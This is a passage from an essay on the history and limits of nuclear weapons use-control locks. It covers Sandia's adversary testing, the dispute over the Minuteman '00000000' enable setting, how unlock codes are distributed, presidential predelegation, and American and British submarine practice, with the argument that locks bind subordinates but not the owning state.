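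This is only one case, and the two attempts differed in other ways. The agency's attempt lasted about two weeks, and Kane may have had more time or more switches to experiment with. He also knew that the obvious approaches had probably failed.

More generally, a tester's knowledge matters because a failure to find flaws is stronger evidence of security when the tester was likely to find any that existed. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that a new lock has a serious flaw, and a team of attackers finds nothing. If the team had a 30 percent chance of finding such a flaw, the probability that the lock has one falls to 41 percent. If the team had a 90 percent chance, it falls to 9 percent. Three of the weaker teams, working independently and all finding nothing, would reduce it only to about 26 percent.

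A tester's independence from the lock's designer matters most when an attack fails. Anyone who can open the lock can demonstrate it in front of witnesses, but a failed attack is convincing only if the tester really tried, and someone who shares a budget and a supervisor with the designer may be tempted to stop early. Sandia was therefore sensible to use a mixture of the designers' colleagues, contractors and a separate division, even though a colleague found the best-known flaw.

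The Department of Energy still requires officials to assess how effective use-control features are and to check them periodically against new threats and technologies. For these assessments, its current order refers to joint procedures with the Defense Department that date from January 1981. The order also requires audits of work on nuclear explosives to rest on "competent, independent reviews", which combine the two qualities that Stevens compared. But the official who directs the assessment of use-control features also oversees how the use-control program is managed, so the assessment is not fully independent.

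### Public claims about the locks' strength

The strongest public claim comes from Stein and Feaver, who reported in 1987 a belief that even a national laboratory with drawings could not detonate a protected weapon without the code. In that passage they named no test and did not say who held the belief. The first switch would have failed this standard, since Kane worked at a national laboratory and knew the design. Don Cotter, who had helped promote the original locks, also hinted in 1987 that nobody could bypass a Category F lock.

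Both claims were about newer equipment, so even if they were correct, they did not apply to the many American weapons in Europe that still had only mechanical locks in 1981.

Admiral Gerald Miller was more cautious when he testified to a House subcommittee in March 1976. He said that engineers had developed the devices to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation, and he repeatedly declined to give details because they were highly classified. His statement does not contradict the later claims, because he was describing all the locks, including the oldest, and almost any working lock reduces the probability somewhat.

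The Department of Energy also describes use-control measures cautiously, as ways to make unauthorized use more difficult or to add to the delay. This wording does not support a claim that the newest locks are unbeatable, but it also does not show that officials think they can be beaten, because it has to cover every American weapon, including those without the best features.

Participants at the 2012 workshop, who included current and retired scientists from all three American weapons laboratories, disagreed about how well a weapon could protect itself if stolen. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, some thought it impractical to expect this and suggested assuming that a thief could use any stolen weapon to cause a nuclear explosion. Others thought that the coded locks and arming sequences would make this difficult. A third group wanted an additional layer of protection inside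 the nuclear explosive package, the part of the weapon that produces the explosion.

The first of these views may be a rule for planning rather than a judgment about the hardware. If a government assumes the locks will fail, it will spend more on guards and react faster to a theft, which is prudent even if the locks are excellent. The organizers did not identify speakers, so readers cannot tell whether the pessimists had worked on such locks.

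The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons, had considered adding further self-disabling features and a system that could keep a thief from quickly detonating a stolen weapon. This suggests that officials who could see the classified test results thought there was room for improvement. But the improvements may have been meant for weapons that lacked the best existing protection.

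In July 2016 a failed coup in Turkey, where the United States stores B61 bombs at Incirlik Air Base, led to another public argument over the controls. The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) reported that experts were "sharply divided". Wesley Clark, a former NATO supreme commander, said that having a captured bomb would be like having "a block of concrete". Bob Peurifoy, who had worked on the first launch-sensing switches at Sandia, said that the controls might only delay a terrorist. He expected a nuclear explosion if the United States lost custody of the bombs, perhaps not overnight but before long.

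Peurifoy's opinion deserves more weight on the technical question because he had designed weapons and knew how they could fail, whereas Clark had commanded forces that relied on the locks. However, Peurifoy had retired and may not have known the latest equipment.

Estimates of the time needed to defeat a lock varied even more. Rofer (2016), in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, guessed that plotters who got a bomb off the base might defeat its lock "within weeks or months". She had spent 35 years at Los Alamos, where she directed programs in plutonium storage and environmental cleanup. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Consortium News' *Turkey's Nukes*, thought "a few hours and the right tools and training" would be enough to open a storage vault, remove a weapon and bypass its switches.

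These estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred or more, partly because Schlosser assumed intruders with the right training and Rofer assumed intruders with no special knowledge. Neither writer described a test that would settle the matter. Rofer referred readers to Bellovin's work on how the locks operate, but Bellovin had concluded that he knew nothing definite. She also wrote that classification and her limited knowledge of the base kept her from fully discussing a seizure by the Turkish government. The strength of the locks would matter most in that case, because a government could keep the bombs and work on them for months.

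In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress, Woolf (2016) treated the lock as one part of a larger defense, in which storage and use-control features delay intruders while security forces regain control. Woolf noted speculation that a determined group with inside help might eventually disable the locks, but considered success extremely unlikely because American and NATO forces would be trying to recover the weapon the whole time.

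### Why outsiders cannot check

The U.S. Department of Energy order *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs*, approved in August 2026, puts information about use controls into two restricted categories. Sigma 14 covers ways someone could use an American nuclear weapon without authorization or prevent its authorized use. Sigma 15 covers the design and function of use-control systems. People need formal authorization to see either kind, and they may discuss a particular item only with others who have that authorization and a specific need to know it.

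There are good reasons for this secrecy. A weapon can stay in service for decades, and the military cannot quickly replace a lock throughout the stockpile if someone publishes a way to defeat it. But the same rules prevent independent experts from testing the claims. If a blackhat defeated a current lock, the public would probably hear nothing, because the result would fall under U.S. Department of Energy restrictions. The public would also hear nothing if every attack failed, so silence is almost no evidence either way. Kane's success became public only because Stevens described it about forty years later in an internal history, which officials released with deletions.

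Others have also had few chances to find a weakness. There is no public record of an outsider obtaining a locked American weapon and having time to work on it. Even if ten determined attempts had all failed, the success rate could still be as high as 26 percent per attempt, at 95 percent confidence. It would take 59 failures to bring that upper limit below 5 percent. The calculation assumes that future attackers will be no better than past ones, which can be an unsafe assumption, since Kane succeeded after the codebreakers had failed.

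By Stevens's definition, Sandia's adversary simulation for use control also covered only the protective hardware, not code management or other administrative procedures. It could show that a switch resisted every known attack, but not that the people holding its code would keep it secret.

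## Who holds the codes, and the dispute over 00000000

Sandia's blackhats tested whether an intruder could open a lock without its code, but even a perfect lock can't stop someone who has the code. The best-known example is the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile from the 1960s on. Its launch crews had a panel with wheels for entering an eight-digit code, and in the early 1970s they kept every wheel at zero. Bruce Blair, who had served on one of those crews, called this a code that everyone knew, but the Air Force told Congress that eight zeros had never enabled a missile.

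### What each code protects against

Bellovin explains on a Columbia University web page that the codes an American president carries identify the president to the officers who receive an order, and do not unlock any weapon. He repeats two stories from Feaver, that Jimmy Carter left his codes in clothes that went to the dry cleaner, and that the FBI took Ronald Reagan's along with his clothing after the attempt on his life. Someone who found the codes might have tried to use them to impersonate the president.

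An authorization code lets an honest crew reject a false order. Admiral Miller told Congress in 1976 that such checks ran down the chain of command almost to the weapon, and in some cases all the way. These checks do not restrain a crew that has decided to launch without an order, because that crew has no reason to perform them. An unlock code can stop such a crew if the crew does not already have it.

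According to Bellovin, the military distributes unlock codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, and controls authorization codes much more tightly. Some Air Force bases keep unlock codes on hand, apparently in encrypted form, and in an emergency the staff must destroy them before almost anything else.

### How widely to distribute unlock codes

Don Cotter of Sandia described the basic trade-off in 1987. If too many places hold the codes, the government may lose control of the weapons, but if too few do, an enemy attack may destroy every copy and leave the weapons locked when the president wants to use them.

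Suppose each headquarters that holds a code has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed in an attack, and a 1 percent chance each year of leaking the code in peacetime. If these events are independent, the risks change with the number of holders as follows:

| Places holding the code | Chance that an attack destroys every copy | Chance of at least one leak per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
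| 3 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | Negligible | 63% |

The first few extra copies of the codes make it much more likely that one survives an attack, but later ones add almost nothing except more chances of a leak. An enemy would aim at all the headquarters at once, so the losses would not be independent, and planners would want holders in different kinds of places.

American planners had good reason to worry about losing headquarters. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official history, judged that if a strike on Washington caught the president, it would be hard even to identify and find the senior surviving authority. From February 1961 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept a general and a small staff in the air at all times in case it lost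 its Nebraska headquarters. In 1967 it also began using six Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters that could broadcast the attack order if other links failed. An unlock code sent with the order depends on the same links.

Group codes, which let headquarters unlock some weapons and not others, also limit the damage from a leak. If 1,000 missiles are divided into squadrons of 50, each with its own code, one leaked code exposes 50 missiles instead of all 1,000, but headquarters has 20 codes to protect instead of one.

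Rekeying, or replacing a code, limits how long a leaked code is useful. If custodians change a code once a year, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for six months on average. Cotter wrote that the Defense Department's scheme also let commanders take back control during or after a crisis, as Agnew had wanted. The Air Force now changes the Minuteman launch and enable codes every year in an operation called Olympic Step. MilitarySpot reports that crews recently began sending the new codes to the missiles from their launch centers, so maintenance teams no longer have to visit each silo to install them.

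### The launch-enable system on Minuteman

Each underground launch center controlled ten Minuteman missiles, and five centers formed a squadron. Two officers in a center had to turn their keys together to send a launch command, and the command counted as one vote. A launch normally required votes from two centers, so an unauthorized launch would have needed at least four people.

In July 1961, before the first Minuteman missiles entered service, McNamara wrote to the secretary of the Air Force about the system's flexibility and safety. A committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive, examined both and reported its findings in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). The committee thought the crews' behavior was the hardest thing to predict. SAC usually required two people for any nuclear weapons operation, but the committee wanted more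 than two for Minuteman because 50 missiles might launch at once. It also warned against treating the decisions of people in similar surroundings as independent, noting that aircraft hijackings came in spurts.

The committee recommended a launch-enable system that would keep every missile disabled until an order to enable it arrived over SAC's alert network. It first considered putting one or more officers in a hardened room beside each silo to operate a switch. The Air Force's missile developers objected that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the operating cost over five years. The committee settled for switches operated remotely from the launch center. This put the switches in the same room as the officer who would launch the missiles, and under the control of the people who were supposed to wait for the order. The committee listed the arrangement as a remaining problem.

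A launch-enable system keeps a missile from accepting a launch command. It is separate from a permissive action link in the warhead, so a thief who removed the warhead would leave the launch-enable system behind. Accounts of the zeros often omit this distinction, partly because the Defense Department defines permissive action links broadly enough to include devices that prevent launching.

Kennedy's Memorandum 160 did not cover Minuteman either, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense was still deferring a decision on a permissive link for the missile. That November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of the procedures for permissive links. According to the archive descriptions, neither paper ordered a coded lock on Minuteman.

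### Blair's account and the Air Force's denial

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recalled asking McNamara in January 2004 about the locks on Minuteman missiles. McNamara answered confidently that he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential to central control. Blair told him that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," and asked who had authorized it.

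According to Blair, SAC quietly decided to set the locks to all zeros to get around the safeguard, and the launch checklist instructed crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialed in any other digit. Blair had firsthand knowledge, having served as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson 2018, *Q&A*). After leaving the Air Force, he pressed it to guard against terrorists who might seize a launch center, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the danger. He wrote that the locks "were activated in 1977."

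The story spread widely only in 2013, and its details changed. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was* (2013) reported that SAC had set the code on "all 50" missiles almost as soon as McNamara left office. But the force had grown to 1,000 missiles under McNamara, and Blair had not said when SAC chose the zeros.

The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the reports were true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* quotes the January 2014 reply, in which the military said that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), a blog post that gives more of the reply, includes its description of the safeguards. A crew first had to enable the missile, and in a separate step two launch centers had to command the launch, using codes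 that the centers did not store.

Blair (2015) answered with passages from the Air Force's own manuals and a declassified SAC history. He accused the Air Force of describing the later procedure as if it had applied throughout the 1970s and leaving out a major change in 1977.

### What the manuals show

The earliest of Blair's documents on the zeros is an unclassified Minuteman manual with changes up to June 1973. A picture in it shows the launch-enable panel with eight wheels, labeled for inserting a code and all at zero. Its instructions say that under normal conditions the wheels "will be set at 00000000". In the launch checklist, the crew turns a switch on this panel to enable the missiles. The checklist has no step for entering a code and does not mention an unlock code.

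The revised checklist of March 1978 adds a step in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. The normal setting of the wheels had also changed to a repeating pattern of the letter P and the number 7. The first manual covers the Minuteman II and the second the Minuteman III, so the two alone would not prove that the procedure had changed. SAC's history for 1977 describes the change and the reason for it, which removes most of the doubt.

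SAC wanted the program, called Rivet Save, to save money on crews. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* reports that it cut the number of crew members by a third. The remaining crews would stand watch more often, so SAC planned to let one officer sleep during the shift. That conflicted with the rule that two qualified people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. Blair claimed that crews had been breaking the rule and sleeping on duty all along. The National Park Service dates the start of single 24-hour shifts at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota to July 1977, which fits this account.

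SAC wanted a technical barrier to stop one officer from launching missiles without authorization while the other slept. According to SAC's history, it first had to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code". It then installed a remodeled panel that could enable missiles only with an unlock code sent from outside in the launch order. Blair noted that such an order is about the length of a tweet.

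The SAC history attributes the change to the new staffing plan, though Blair's warnings may have helped. SAC adopted a code from outside when doing so made smaller crews possible, much as the services had accepted locks in Europe for the sake of dispersal. Blair's column could suggest that his warnings led to the change, and *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) goes further, saying that crews got real codes after Blair "blew the whistle to Congress".

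These documents establish that the panel was set to zeros in 1973, and Blair's service supports the same conclusion for 1972 to 1974. The documents do not support the common claim that the zeros dated from 1962. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), by a retired Air Force sergeant, describes the enable panel for the first Minuteman model as having ten toggle switches, one for each missile, and no code wheels. The wheels probably came with newer launch-center equipment, which was installed in a modification that began in the late 1960s.

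### A code or the absence of one

Blair maintained that the zeros were a working code that all the crews knew. He wrote that crews knew their missiles would not accept a launch command unless the panel was set to 00000000.

But the 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code", already in the launch center's equipment, which became available for transmission to the missiles when the crew turned the enable switch. The SAC history's phrase about removing the enable code from the center also suggests a stored code, because replacing a panel could remove a stored code or make it useless on its own, but could not remove eight zeros. Nuclear Companion describes a later version of the panel that needed both a stored secure code and an unlock code from the launch order.

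Most likely, the stored code enabled the missiles and the zeros were a neutral setting, with nothing for the crew to add. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true, since the code that reached the missile was not 00000000. This would also explain why SAC had to remodel the panel in 1977. If the zeros had been an ordinary combination, SAC could have switched to a secret one without remodeling, although it may also have wanted a longer code. Blair could still be right that any other setting would have stopped a launch, because the equipment might have combined the digits on the wheels with the stored code. The quoted passages of the manual do not explain how the two interacted.

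The answer makes little difference to how well the system restrained the crews. Under either explanation, a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside, and the SAC history confirms this by referring to an independent launch capability. The reply to Congress did not address that point, and it denied one description of the old arrangement without saying what the arrangement had been.

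Eight wheels allow 100 million settings. If the right one had been secret, someone with ten attempts would have had a 1 in 10 million chance of finding it. With the setting printed in an unclassified manual, every crew member could get it right the first time. The wheels could be a strong barrier only if the people who set them wanted to restrain the crews and kept the code secret. Changing the code would not have helped if SAC had printed each new setting in the manual too.

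The zeros alone could not launch a missile. HuffPost pointed out when the story resurfaced that crews also needed keys from a safe and a verified order. The need for a verified order restrained only crews that intended to obey the rules. The requirement for two officers and two votes would have stopped one unstable officer, but it was weaker against several people acting together or attackers who seized two launch centers. It also relied on an assumption of independence that Fletcher's committee had warned against.

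### Whether SAC meant to defeat civilian control

Blair's claim about SAC's motive is harder to support than his account of the panel. He wrote that SAC chose the zeros to circumvent the safeguard because it worried less about unauthorized launches than about anything that might interfere with a wartime order. He cited no document recording that decision, and as a junior officer in the early 1970s he could see the practice but may not have known the reason for it.

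The charge does fit SAC's general outlook. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist who reviewed Blair's information, concluded that SAC had generally resisted technical safeguards because they might make weapons harder to use in a war. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that planners had "powerfully biased" the president's decision toward launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. With only minutes available, SAC could have seen the need for a code from outside as another way for a launch to fail.

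Bellovin adds that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them. This political motive helps explain resistance to the locks in Europe. It is weaker evidence about Minuteman, since the order did not cover that missile and Kennedy had been dead for almost ten years when the Air Force updated the 1973 manual.

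Civilians had also accepted much of the arrangement. Fletcher's committee, which consisted mostly of scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research institutes, agreed to give the crews control of the enable switches to save money and time. The zeros violated no known presidential order. SAC also did not hide the setting very carefully, since it appeared in an unclassified manual.

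McNamara's reaction is the best evidence that SAC misled its civilian superiors, but he was recalling events from about forty years earlier. He may have been thinking of the launch-enable system that followed from the review he had requested in 1961. He left office in early 1968, so SAC may have installed most or all of the panels with code wheels after that. In that case the locks he remembered were probably toggle switches, and nobody had to set them to zero to defeat them.

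The evidence therefore supports a more limited charge than Blair's. SAC wanted crews to be able to launch without outside help, and it kept that arrangement until it had its own reason to change. No one has proved that any officer deliberately disabled a safeguard that civilians had ordered. A SAC record from the late 1960s explaining the choice of zeros could settle the matter.

Even without any deception, former secretary of defense Robert McNamara believed for decades that a code had restrained the crews. He knew that the equipment was in place, but could not tell from that how SAC had set it. An inspector could have corrected his mistake by reading the launch checklist or asking a crew to demonstrate the procedure.

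### Who held the code after 1977

Rivet Save took the code away from the launch crews but did not give it to the president. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* reported in 1988 that crews had to dial a 16-digit code to enable their missiles and that only the president or a successor had the numbers. The SAC history agrees that crews had to dial a code but does not give its length. The claim that only the president or a successor had the numbers is probably wrong. Bellovin distinguishes the president's identification codes from unlock codes and writes that senior officers had access to the numbers for the missiles.

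Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on more recent practice, reports that the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command, which took over SAC's role, supply the codes for enabling and launching missiles. A code controller compared enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. Two crews must still vote to launch it, and other crews can override a center that tries to block an authorized launch.

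The president's authority to order a launch rests on law and procedure. The unlock code gives physical control to anyone who can put it into a valid message, including military staff at headquarters. Since 1977 a Minuteman crew acting alone has faced a real technical barrier that the officers who hold and send the code do not face.

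## Why the locks bind subordinates but not the owning state

The officers who send the Minuteman codes work for the same government that built the locks and chose the codes. A permissive action link therefore restrains people in one direction only, for reasons that follow step by step:

1. A coded lock opens when someone enters an accepted code, whatever that person's reason for wanting the weapon.
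2. The owning state designs the lock, makes the codes and decides who receives them and when.
3. It also services the weapon, so its technicians can change the codes or take the lock out.
4. If the state decides to use the weapon, it can therefore open the lock or do without it. A custodian, an ally or a thief who lacks the code cannot.

The lock enforces the state's orders on other people but does not limit the state itself. The official aim of use control, preventing unauthorized use, does not limit the state either, because the owning state decides what counts as authorized.

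### Releasing codes early

In the memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Wiesner reassured Kennedy that headquarters could release the combination to the custodian in the field, which would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today". The US government could therefore cancel the effect of its own locks by sending a message, and an ally looking at the weapon afterwards would see no difference.

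The Air Force was free to bypass the locks and routinely did so. For example, B-1 crews unlocked their bombs before takeoff, and the Air Force left the Minuteman code wheels at zero.

### Delegating authority in advance

A president can also authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this practice to Eisenhower. In February 1956 he asked the National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack. The policy he approved the next month, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (reproduced in The President and the Bomb), left it to the president to decide on any advance authorization. In April he authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

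Broader guidelines followed in May 1957, and detailed instructions in 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among the commanders who received this authority. They could use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president and either the United States suffered a nuclear attack or Soviet or Chinese forces made a major assault on large American forces abroad. The permission lapsed as soon as they could reach him or his successor. Apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones, so the commander in Europe could have answered a conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons.

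Eisenhower worked to narrow the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* set out the orders for one of these commands. They required the commander to respect any agreement with the host country when retaliating from friendly territory, but this limit, like the others, was only a written instruction.

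Kennedy learned of the authorizations the day before his inauguration, when Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book containing them, which was carried in the president's emergency satchel (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Eleven days later, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a large Soviet military move and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the authorizations in force. When he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, the American commander there still had permission to use those weapons without asking in some emergencies.

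A commander with advance authority would have needed only the unlock code to use a locked weapon. The released documents do not show whether commanders in Europe had the codes, but Wiesner had written that any level of command could hold them, so the locks were compatible with delegation. No lock or other hardware could have kept a president from delegating too much.

Later presidents reduced the delegation by changing the orders. Until October 1968, standing instructions code-named Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. That month, all the advisers at a meeting with President Johnson recommended revising the instructions, and he agreed. The last formal delegation seems to have ended in 1992. It had allowed the head of North American air defense to use low-yield weapons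 under severe restrictions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made it easier to wait for the president.

### American submarines

For decades the United States left coded locks off the missiles on its submarines. According to Bellovin's Columbia University page, the Navy's reasons were that the weapons faced little risk of capture at sea, no foreign personnel had custody of them, and communication with a submerged submarine was unreliable. The Navy relied on crew procedures instead. A launch required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the participation of most of the crew. Some other naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had locks that became active only when the weapons came ashore.

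The first two reasons are good, but they concern thieves and allies, not a crew that launches without orders. The procedures did make such a launch difficult, because a captain would have had to persuade or deceive many people. Deceiving them might have been easier in a crisis, when they expected an order.

The communications problem was a stronger objection to locks. A submarine might lose contact because an attack had destroyed the headquarters ashore, which is when the United States would most want it to be able to retaliate. If the code existed only at headquarters, the same attack would leave the submarine unable to launch its missiles.

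Even so, the government eventually added a control. The Defense Department finished installing the Trident Coded Control Device in 1997. According to Knight-Boyle, that was when crews completely lost the technical ability to launch while out of contact with higher authority. Minuteman crews had lost their independent launch capability twenty years earlier. Submarines were still hard to capture and hard to reach by radio in 1997, so those facts had never ruled out a coded control. The government had come to weigh them differently, and it was free throughout to decide whether to have the control.

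### British weapons

Britain's WE.177 bomb, which entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1966, had a lock that opened with a key and used no code. According to *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Walker, 2019), the bomb's steering committee adopted a safety lock in March 1964 to keep people away from the switches that set the weapon. The committee wanted to prevent both an irregular detonation and "dudding", which would leave the bomb unable to explode. British television later showed the lock's cylindrical key, and critics complained that one person could use it to change the settings. The lock could keep a meddler out, but an air base that had the key could open it without anything from London.

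The bomb had other safeguards. It needed at least five separate inputs or actions to produce its designed yield, as well as the correct power supply and release conditions from the aircraft. A crew flying a real mission could supply these with or without orders.

British Trident submarines have no permissive action links. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later oversaw policy on nuclear command and control at the Ministry of Defence, attributes this in *United Kingdom* to the policy of "last resort". Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. The captain may open it only after a long procedure to establish that this has probably happened. The letter would be useless if the submarine then needed a code from London, so each submarine sails with everything it needs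 to launch. Britain could have put an unlock code in the safe that holds the letter, but the lock would then have added little protection beyond that of the safe.

When a living prime minister sends a launch order, two officers on the submarine other than the captain authenticate and decode it. This protects an obedient crew from a forged message. When Keir Starmer visited HMS Vanguard in March 2025, the captain showed him where the crew keeps the launch key (The Japan Times, 2025). Only the prime minister can authorize a British strike, but the means of carrying it out are on the submarine.

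The British government was long unwilling to discuss this. In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked in the House of Lords whether Britain's American-made Trident missiles would have coded controls, whether those controls would be exclusively British, and how the government could verify it. Lord Henley replied for the government that it did not comment on such details but that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995). Britain draws its missiles from a pool shared with the United States. The United States was then adding a coded control to its Trident submarines, while Britain went without one, so the choice depended on the owner's policy, not the type of missile.

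### A president who gives a valid order

An American launch crew receives the unlock codes as part of the launch order. According to Knight-Boyle, the president tells a command center, probably the one at the Pentagon, which attack plan to carry out, and proves his identity with a code printed on a card. Within about a minute, the center's staff could send an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes the plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the message.

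A lock can stop a crew that has no code. Once the crew has the code, the lock will open even if the order to use the weapon was illegal, was based on a false alarm, or came from a president who was drunk or confused.

Any check on such an order has to come from people. Kehler said he would have responded to a president's unexpected call for a nuclear strike by asking what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but only those at the command center and at Strategic Command would know enough to recognize one. A launch crew underground would see only a valid message. Refusals there might not prevent a launch, since two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles.

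Senior officials have tried to add a check informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if President Nixon gave a launch order. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle points out that their subordinates had no obligation to comply.

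The locks do make the president dependent on the officers who send the unlock codes. The president's card does not contain those codes, so if the command center refused to send them, a crew willing to obey a direct telephone call from the president could not launch. But the decision to refuse would depend on the officers' own judgment, and the lock would work just as well for officers who sent the codes without question.

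Congress could require a second official's consent and enforce the rule with hardware, for example by giving each official half of a code. Knight-Boyle doubts that general proposals for two-person control would work. The second official would probably be a presidential appointee, would gain a veto over an elected president, and might be dead or out of reach during an attack. Such a lock could restrain a president while the rule lasted, but the government could still repeal the rule and remove the lock.

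### Principals and agents

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) describes these relationships by treating civilian leaders as a principal and the armed forces as their agent. The principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about conditions in the field and may want something different. The principal can monitor the agent and punish disobedience, but monitoring takes substantial resources and is often incomplete.

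Punishment is also of little use after an unauthorized nuclear launch, because the harm is done. Coded locks therefore appeal to civilian leaders, who do not have to watch every crew or threaten it with a court-martial if it cannot use the weapon without a code. When communications are likely to fail, leaders may prefer to give commanders more discretion. Eisenhower did this in his instructions to commanders, and British prime ministers may do it in their letters.

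Feaver argues that civilian leaders have "the right to be wrong", meaning that the armed forces should carry out a lawful decision even if they think it foolish. A permissive action link fits this idea closely because it holds the military to the president's decision, good or bad. The president is an agent of the voters, but they have no comparable device to control the president. Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that a president would need many people's cooperation to launch a strike, and that their questions would slow it down. But he also said that officers presume an order from a competent authority to be legal.

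The lock helps the principal only while the principal, or someone loyal to it, controls the codes. Strategic Air Command was the president's agent, but before 1977 it had in practice taken over the principal's position, because it decided what its crews needed to enable a Minuteman missile and chose to require nothing from outside.

### Factions and coups

A lock can bind some of the people who make up the owning state, since they may disagree or even fight each other. This weakens the claim that locks do not bind the owning state. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria revolted against President de Gaulle. According to an account that Bellovin quotes on his Columbia University page, which gives the year as 1960, the government ordered the detonation of a nuclear device there to keep it out of the military's hands. With a coded lock and the codes in Paris, de Gaulle could have left the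 device where it was and still kept the rebels from using it immediately. The revolt collapsed within days, so a lock that took weeks to defeat would have been enough.

Plotters who seized the capital, however, might capture the codes or the officers who knew them. The locks would then keep units loyal to the old government from using their weapons. If the plotters won, they would also control the weapons plant and its technicians. They would then be the owning state, and the locks would bind them no more than they had bound the old government.

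This objection is correct, so the argument must be narrower. A lock binds everyone except those who control its codes and maintenance, who may be only part of the government. It can give them time to respond to a mutiny or a coup, but it cannot stop a government that is united in wanting to use the weapon.

### Two states and two keys

A lock could in principle bind the owning state if it required two codes and another state held one of them, because each state could then veto the weapon's use. But the second state would have to be sure that the owner had never learned its code and that no other code would work. The Category D switch accepted multiple codes, so an owner could easily include a spare. The second state would also have to keep the owner from taking the weapon back to its plant and replacing the lock. Published histories describe no coded lock that two states shared on these terms.

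The closest real case to a lock that binds the owning state is the dual-key control of American Thor missiles in Britain, which the Royal Air Force operated from 1958 to 1963, as Gower notes. British crews had charge of the missiles and an American officer held the second key, so an authorized launch needed both countries. The arrangement bound both in that limited sense, since the United States could not fire a Thor from a British base without British help unless it took over the site.

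However, the arrangement depended on people guarding their keys, and the congressional tour of 1960 had found one hanging on a wall. The United States also owned the Thor warheads and could have withdrawn them, and it had bombers and other missiles that needed no British key. Britain could therefore veto Thor launches but not an American decision to use nuclear weapons.

American presidents were reluctant to give allies a veto even in writing. In 1943 Roosevelt promised Churchill that neither country would use atomic weapons against third parties without the other's consent, but that agreement did not survive the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked Truman for a new commitment in 1950, he got only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. A State Department paper of 1951, which Knight-Boyle quotes, insisted that the president's authority "should be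 in no way limited by commitments to others". Eisenhower accepted a procedure for joint decisions with Britain in 1958, the year the Thor arrangement began, but it depended on "circumstances at the time". In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them "if time permits".

The United States would not promise unconditionally to consult an ally before using nuclear weapons, so it was unlikely to install hardware that let the ally block their use. Britain gained a key to the Thor missiles because its own crews operated them. It had consultation arrangements but no key for the American bombers on its territory and the American cruise missiles that arrived in the 1980s.

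## Locked weapons in another country's hands

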